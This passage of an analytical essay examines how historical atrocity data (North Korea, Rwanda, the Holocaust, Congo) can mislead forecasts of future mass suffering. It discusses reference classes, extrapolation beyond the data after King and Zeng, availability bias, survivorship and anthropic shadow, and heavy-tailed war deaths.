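The number of deaths in North Korea is uncertain, and estimates for the famine of the 1990s alone range from about 240,000 to more than three million. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2025), reviewed conditions in the country from 2014 to May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), it found more surveillance, more forced labour and more severe punishments than a decade earlier. A witness in an earlier report on forced labour, summarised in Global Issues' *DPR Korea* (2024), said that guards beat workers who missed the daily quota and cut their food. Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026) mentions reports of more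 public executions.

A rough comparison with Rwanda shows how the ranking can change. About 500,000 Tutsi died there in some hundred days. Even if every one of them had suffered terribly for the whole period, that would come to about 137,000 years of suffering. North Korea's 26 million people live through 260 million years in a decade. If only one year in a hundred is a year of severe suffering, the total is 2.6 million, or 19 times as much. (The one in a hundred is a guess, and the comparison leaves out the grief of Rwanda's survivors and the decades of life that the victims lost.)

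Counting years in terrible conditions is better than counting bodies, but it relies on weaker evidence. According to JURIST's *UN reports North Korea human rights worsened over past decade* (2025), the UN's 2025 report drew on 314 interviews with escapees, along with other UN and civil society sources. Most escapees come from provinces near China, and people whom the state treated badly had more reason to leave. North Korea rejects such findings altogether, and its foreign ministry has accused the UN secretary-general of following "hostile forces" (Kim, *North Korea slams UN report on human rights abuses as ‘propaganda’*, 2026). But nobody can check the government's denial because it lets no investigators in.

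### Reading a motive from a result

Inferring intent from a huge death toll can be a mistake, because greed, neglect, fear and hatred can all kill the same number of people. Straus, who has tried to define genocide in a way that researchers can measure, admits that "It's difficult to know what's in people's minds". He suggests looking at the pattern of violence, such as whether the killers select a group, keep killing over a long period and aim to leave nobody alive.

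Comparing how the same people treated different victims can also help. About 57 percent of Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, compared with only about 4 percent of British and American prisoners. The Germans could keep prisoners alive when they wanted to, so a shortage of food for so many prisoners doesn't adequately explain the Soviet deaths. But planners in Berlin had decided to feed German soldiers and civilians at the expense of people whose lives they considered worthless, so even this comparison doesn't show that the Germans wanted Soviet prisoners to suffer as an end in itself.

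### Are only intended deaths informative?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* leaves most unintended deaths out of its count, partly in the expectation that technology will remove unwanted harms. It also compares this choice with the law, which punishes murder more severely than manslaughter partly because murder is a better guide to what the person will do next. A defender of this choice can add that once famines are counted, there is no obvious place to stop. Epidemics would have to be counted too, and then cancer and old age, which kill most people and reveal nobody's wishes.

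One objection is that unintended suffering may be far larger than deliberately inflicted suffering, and may also last. Wild animals probably suffer more from hunger, disease and predators than all the victims of ideology, and people who love wilderness might want to preserve it or even spread it to other planets. The usual answer is that these people might agree to help the animals in return for something else, while someone who thinks the suffering is deserved has no reason to accept such a deal.

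That answer is reasonable about motives, but it doesn't justify the essay's method of counting. Most intended killings were means to an end. Stalin had people shot because he thought they threatened him, so their deaths are weak evidence of a desire for suffering for its own sake. And some unintended deaths reveal much about what rulers valued. In 1960, Mao's government had millions of tonnes of grain in reserve while peasants starved. The list should include famines that a government could have relieved, but it can leave out deaths from old age, which nobody could have prevented at the time.

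It is more useful to ask how much the people in charge would have had to give up to prevent a harm than whether they intended it. If they refused to prevent it even when they would have given up little, the harm could persist despite a great deal of technological progress, whatever they felt about it.

### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often estimate how likely something is by looking at how often it happened in similar cases. The set of similar cases is called the reference class, and there are usually several to choose from. Suppose someone wants to know how likely a ruler who conquered the whole world would be to commit a mass atrocity, and has these (invented) records.

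| Reference class | Cases | Followed by a mass atrocity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All dictatorships | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| All conquests | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The conqueror would belong to three reference classes, because he would run a state, be a dictator and have come to power by conquest. The historical record can't settle which class to use, so a pessimist can pick conquests, an optimist can pick states, and both can say they are following the data.

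Studies also count different things, even when their rates look similar. Rummel found that 141 of 432 regimes, or 33 percent, committed democide, and Harff found that 28 percent of crises led to genocide or politicide. Rummel's rate covers a regime's whole life and a wider range of deaths than Harff's, which covers single crises.

People can also easily mistake a share of deaths for a rate. Totalitarian regimes caused 60 percent of the deaths in the tally by Althaus and his co-authors, but this does not mean that a totalitarian regime has a 60 percent chance of mass killing. To find that chance, one would also have to count the totalitarian regimes that killed few people.

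It is sensible to try several reference classes, report the full range of results, and prefer the class that shares the features thought to cause the killing. A narrower class will resemble the future case more closely but contain fewer examples. Straus thinks forecasting can narrow 193 countries to 10 or 15 that deserve attention, each of which someone must then study closely.

### Where no past case lies

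No reference class covers a future case that is unlike anything before it. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by the political scientists King and Zeng, gives a simple example. If a formula adds $1,000 to a person's income for each extra year of education, it implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000. The formula gives an answer for any number of years, and nothing in the calculation shows when the answer has become silly.

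Suppose past governments had between 0 and 10 units of power, and three researchers each fit a curve to the suffering they caused.

| Government's power | Suffering grows steadily | Suffering levels off at 10 | Suffering accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 (the most so far) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The first two curves give the same values for every government that has ever existed, so no amount of historical research could show which is right. With patchy records, the third might fit about as well. At 100 units, the highest forecast is a hundred times the lowest.

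King and Zeng proved a general version of this. If two models agree near the centre of the data, then the most they can disagree at a distance *d* from it is roughly

(*L*₁ + *L*₂) × *d*,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are limits on how steep the two curves can be. The models need not disagree that much, but the possible gap grows with distance. The usual margins of error do not reveal it, because they assume that the chosen model is correct.

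A case can lie outside the data because its combination of features is unusual, even when no single feature is. There were many autocracies in 1996, but none resembled Canada in other measured respects, so historical data offer little guidance about an autocratic Canada. They offer much more about what would have happened if Poland had returned to autocracy in 1990. King and Zeng took 5,814 yearly observations of countries and asked what would happen if the autocracies became full democracies and the full democracies became autocracies. For 71.6 percent of the observations, answering required extrapolating beyond the data. Estimates of how much democracy would reduce repression in the harshest dictatorships may therefore depend heavily on the researcher's choice of model.

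Total control of the world would be much further outside past experience. Some rulers have controlled nearly everything in a poor country, and others have governed rich ones, but none has been entirely without foreign rivals. There are no past cases involving non-human perpetrators. Every perpetrator so far has been a human being who got tired, aged and feared death, and nobody can estimate the effect of these traits because they have never varied.

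King and Zeng recommend better data, better theory or a different question. Two critics, Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides, proposed other ways to measure the danger of extrapolating. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) concede that their tests may be too cautious if the critics' assumptions are correct, but say those assumptions cannot be tested with the data. A good enough theory allows long extrapolations, as when astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Some simple claims about atrocities may be solid enough to extrapolate from, such as the claim that a ruler with a fixed budget can hold more prisoners if prisons are cheaper. There is no comparable theory of what an unopposed ruler would want after a thousand years.

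### Vivid cases and dull ones

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. In an American study from the 1970s, participants thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

The same thing happens with mass suffering. Far more people outside Africa have heard of the Rwandan genocide than of the wars that followed in neighbouring Congo. Those wars were not concentrated in a hundred days, as the genocide was, and had fewer obvious villains. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that they led to 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Critics think the figure is much too high because it assumes too low a death rate in normal times, but even a fraction of it would exceed Rwanda's toll.

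A writer who relies on the cases that come to mind will find more sadists and fanatics than one who works through a list. It would help to list the cases before reading about them, then sample from the list at random. But less memorable cases are not necessarily more important. Torture is memorable partly because it hurts so much, and a tally that weighted an hour of torture the same as an hour of hunger would give torture too little weight.

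### What extinction would hide

Some events never appear in anyone's history because no one survives to record them. If 1,000 planets like Earth had each faced a 10 percent risk of human extinction up to now, about 900 would still have historians, compared with about 100 if the risk had been 90 percent. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would find no extinction of their own species in the past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is still some evidence that the risk was low.

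Survivorship bias mostly doesn't affect the record of atrocities. If genocides had been ten times as common, people would still be around to write about them, and the record would look different. A worldwide torture state would also have living victims, so its absence from history is evidence that past conditions did not produce one. The exception is an atrocity that could have ended humanity. People can only study wars that stopped short of that, so the record may make nuclear crises look safer than they were.

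Evidence about atrocities can underrepresent the deadliest places, because few people survived to describe them. The Germans murdered more than 430,000 Jews at Bełżec, a death camp in occupied Poland, and only a handful of prisoners survived. Auschwitz, which was also a labour camp, had many thousands of survivors, and some of them wrote books. Readers' picture of the camps therefore comes largely from places where some prisoners had a chance to live.

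### Treating the lack of a precedent as safety

In July 1943 Jan Karski, a Polish courier who had been inside the Warsaw ghetto, told the American judge Felix Frankfurter how the Germans were murdering Poland's Jews. Frankfurter, who was Jewish himself, said he was unable to believe him, though he was not calling him a liar. Nothing in Frankfurter's experience had prepared him for what Karski described.

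How reassuring it is that something has never happened depends on how many chances it had to happen. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. States have existed for about 5,000 years without any of them ruling the world by terror. By the usual 5 percent standard, that record rules out a risk above about 6 percent a century. But for most of those years no ruler could have reached the other continents, let alone governed them. If only the 80 years or so since the Second World War count as real chances, the quiet cannot rule out even a risk of 98 percent a century. (Neither figure is an estimate. They are the largest risks that the record leaves open.)

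The remedy is to count how often people could have committed atrocities as well as how often they did, and the result is sometimes comforting. Christian and Muslim rulers who believed in hell had many centuries, large prisons and skilled torturers, but none of them is known to have tried to keep the wicked in agony for as long as their bodies would last. Although they could not have made the agony eternal, they could have gone much further than they did, which suggests that something besides a lack of means held them back.

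### Treating the worst case so far as a ceiling

A European who in 1913 thought no war could be worse than the Napoleonic Wars would have been wrong by 1918, and someone who then took the First World War as the limit would have been wrong by 1945. War deaths are so heavy-tailed that a war that breaks the record is likely to break it by a wide margin. On Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, such a war has about a 63 percent chance of being more than twice as deadly as the previous record, at least until the size of the world's population limits the death toll.

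Predictions based on past atrocities can go wrong if they ignore what kept the death tolls from being higher. In January 1942 Nazi officials met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, with a list of 11 million Jews whom they meant to include in the "final solution". It covered Britain, Ireland and neutral countries such as Sweden. The Germans and their helpers murdered about six million. The number was limited by how far their armies got and how soon they lost, so it understates how many people they meant to kill. By contrast, Guatemala's army largely stopped its massacres once the surviving villagers were under its control, so more soldiers might not have led to many more deaths.

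A forecast based on the most recent year can go wrong in the same way as one based on the worst year. Geddes describes a study of inflation in Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that the country's competing groups would eventually learn to stop pushing up prices. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 84 percent in 1955 to 10 percent. Inflation soon rose again and became hyperinflation in the 1970s. Straus said in his 2016 interview that war was in decline and mass killing much less likely than in earlier decades, though he allowed that this could change. But the number of conflicts reached a record in 2025. A forecaster who assumed from that record that conflicts would keep increasing would be repeating Hirschman's mistake in the other direction.
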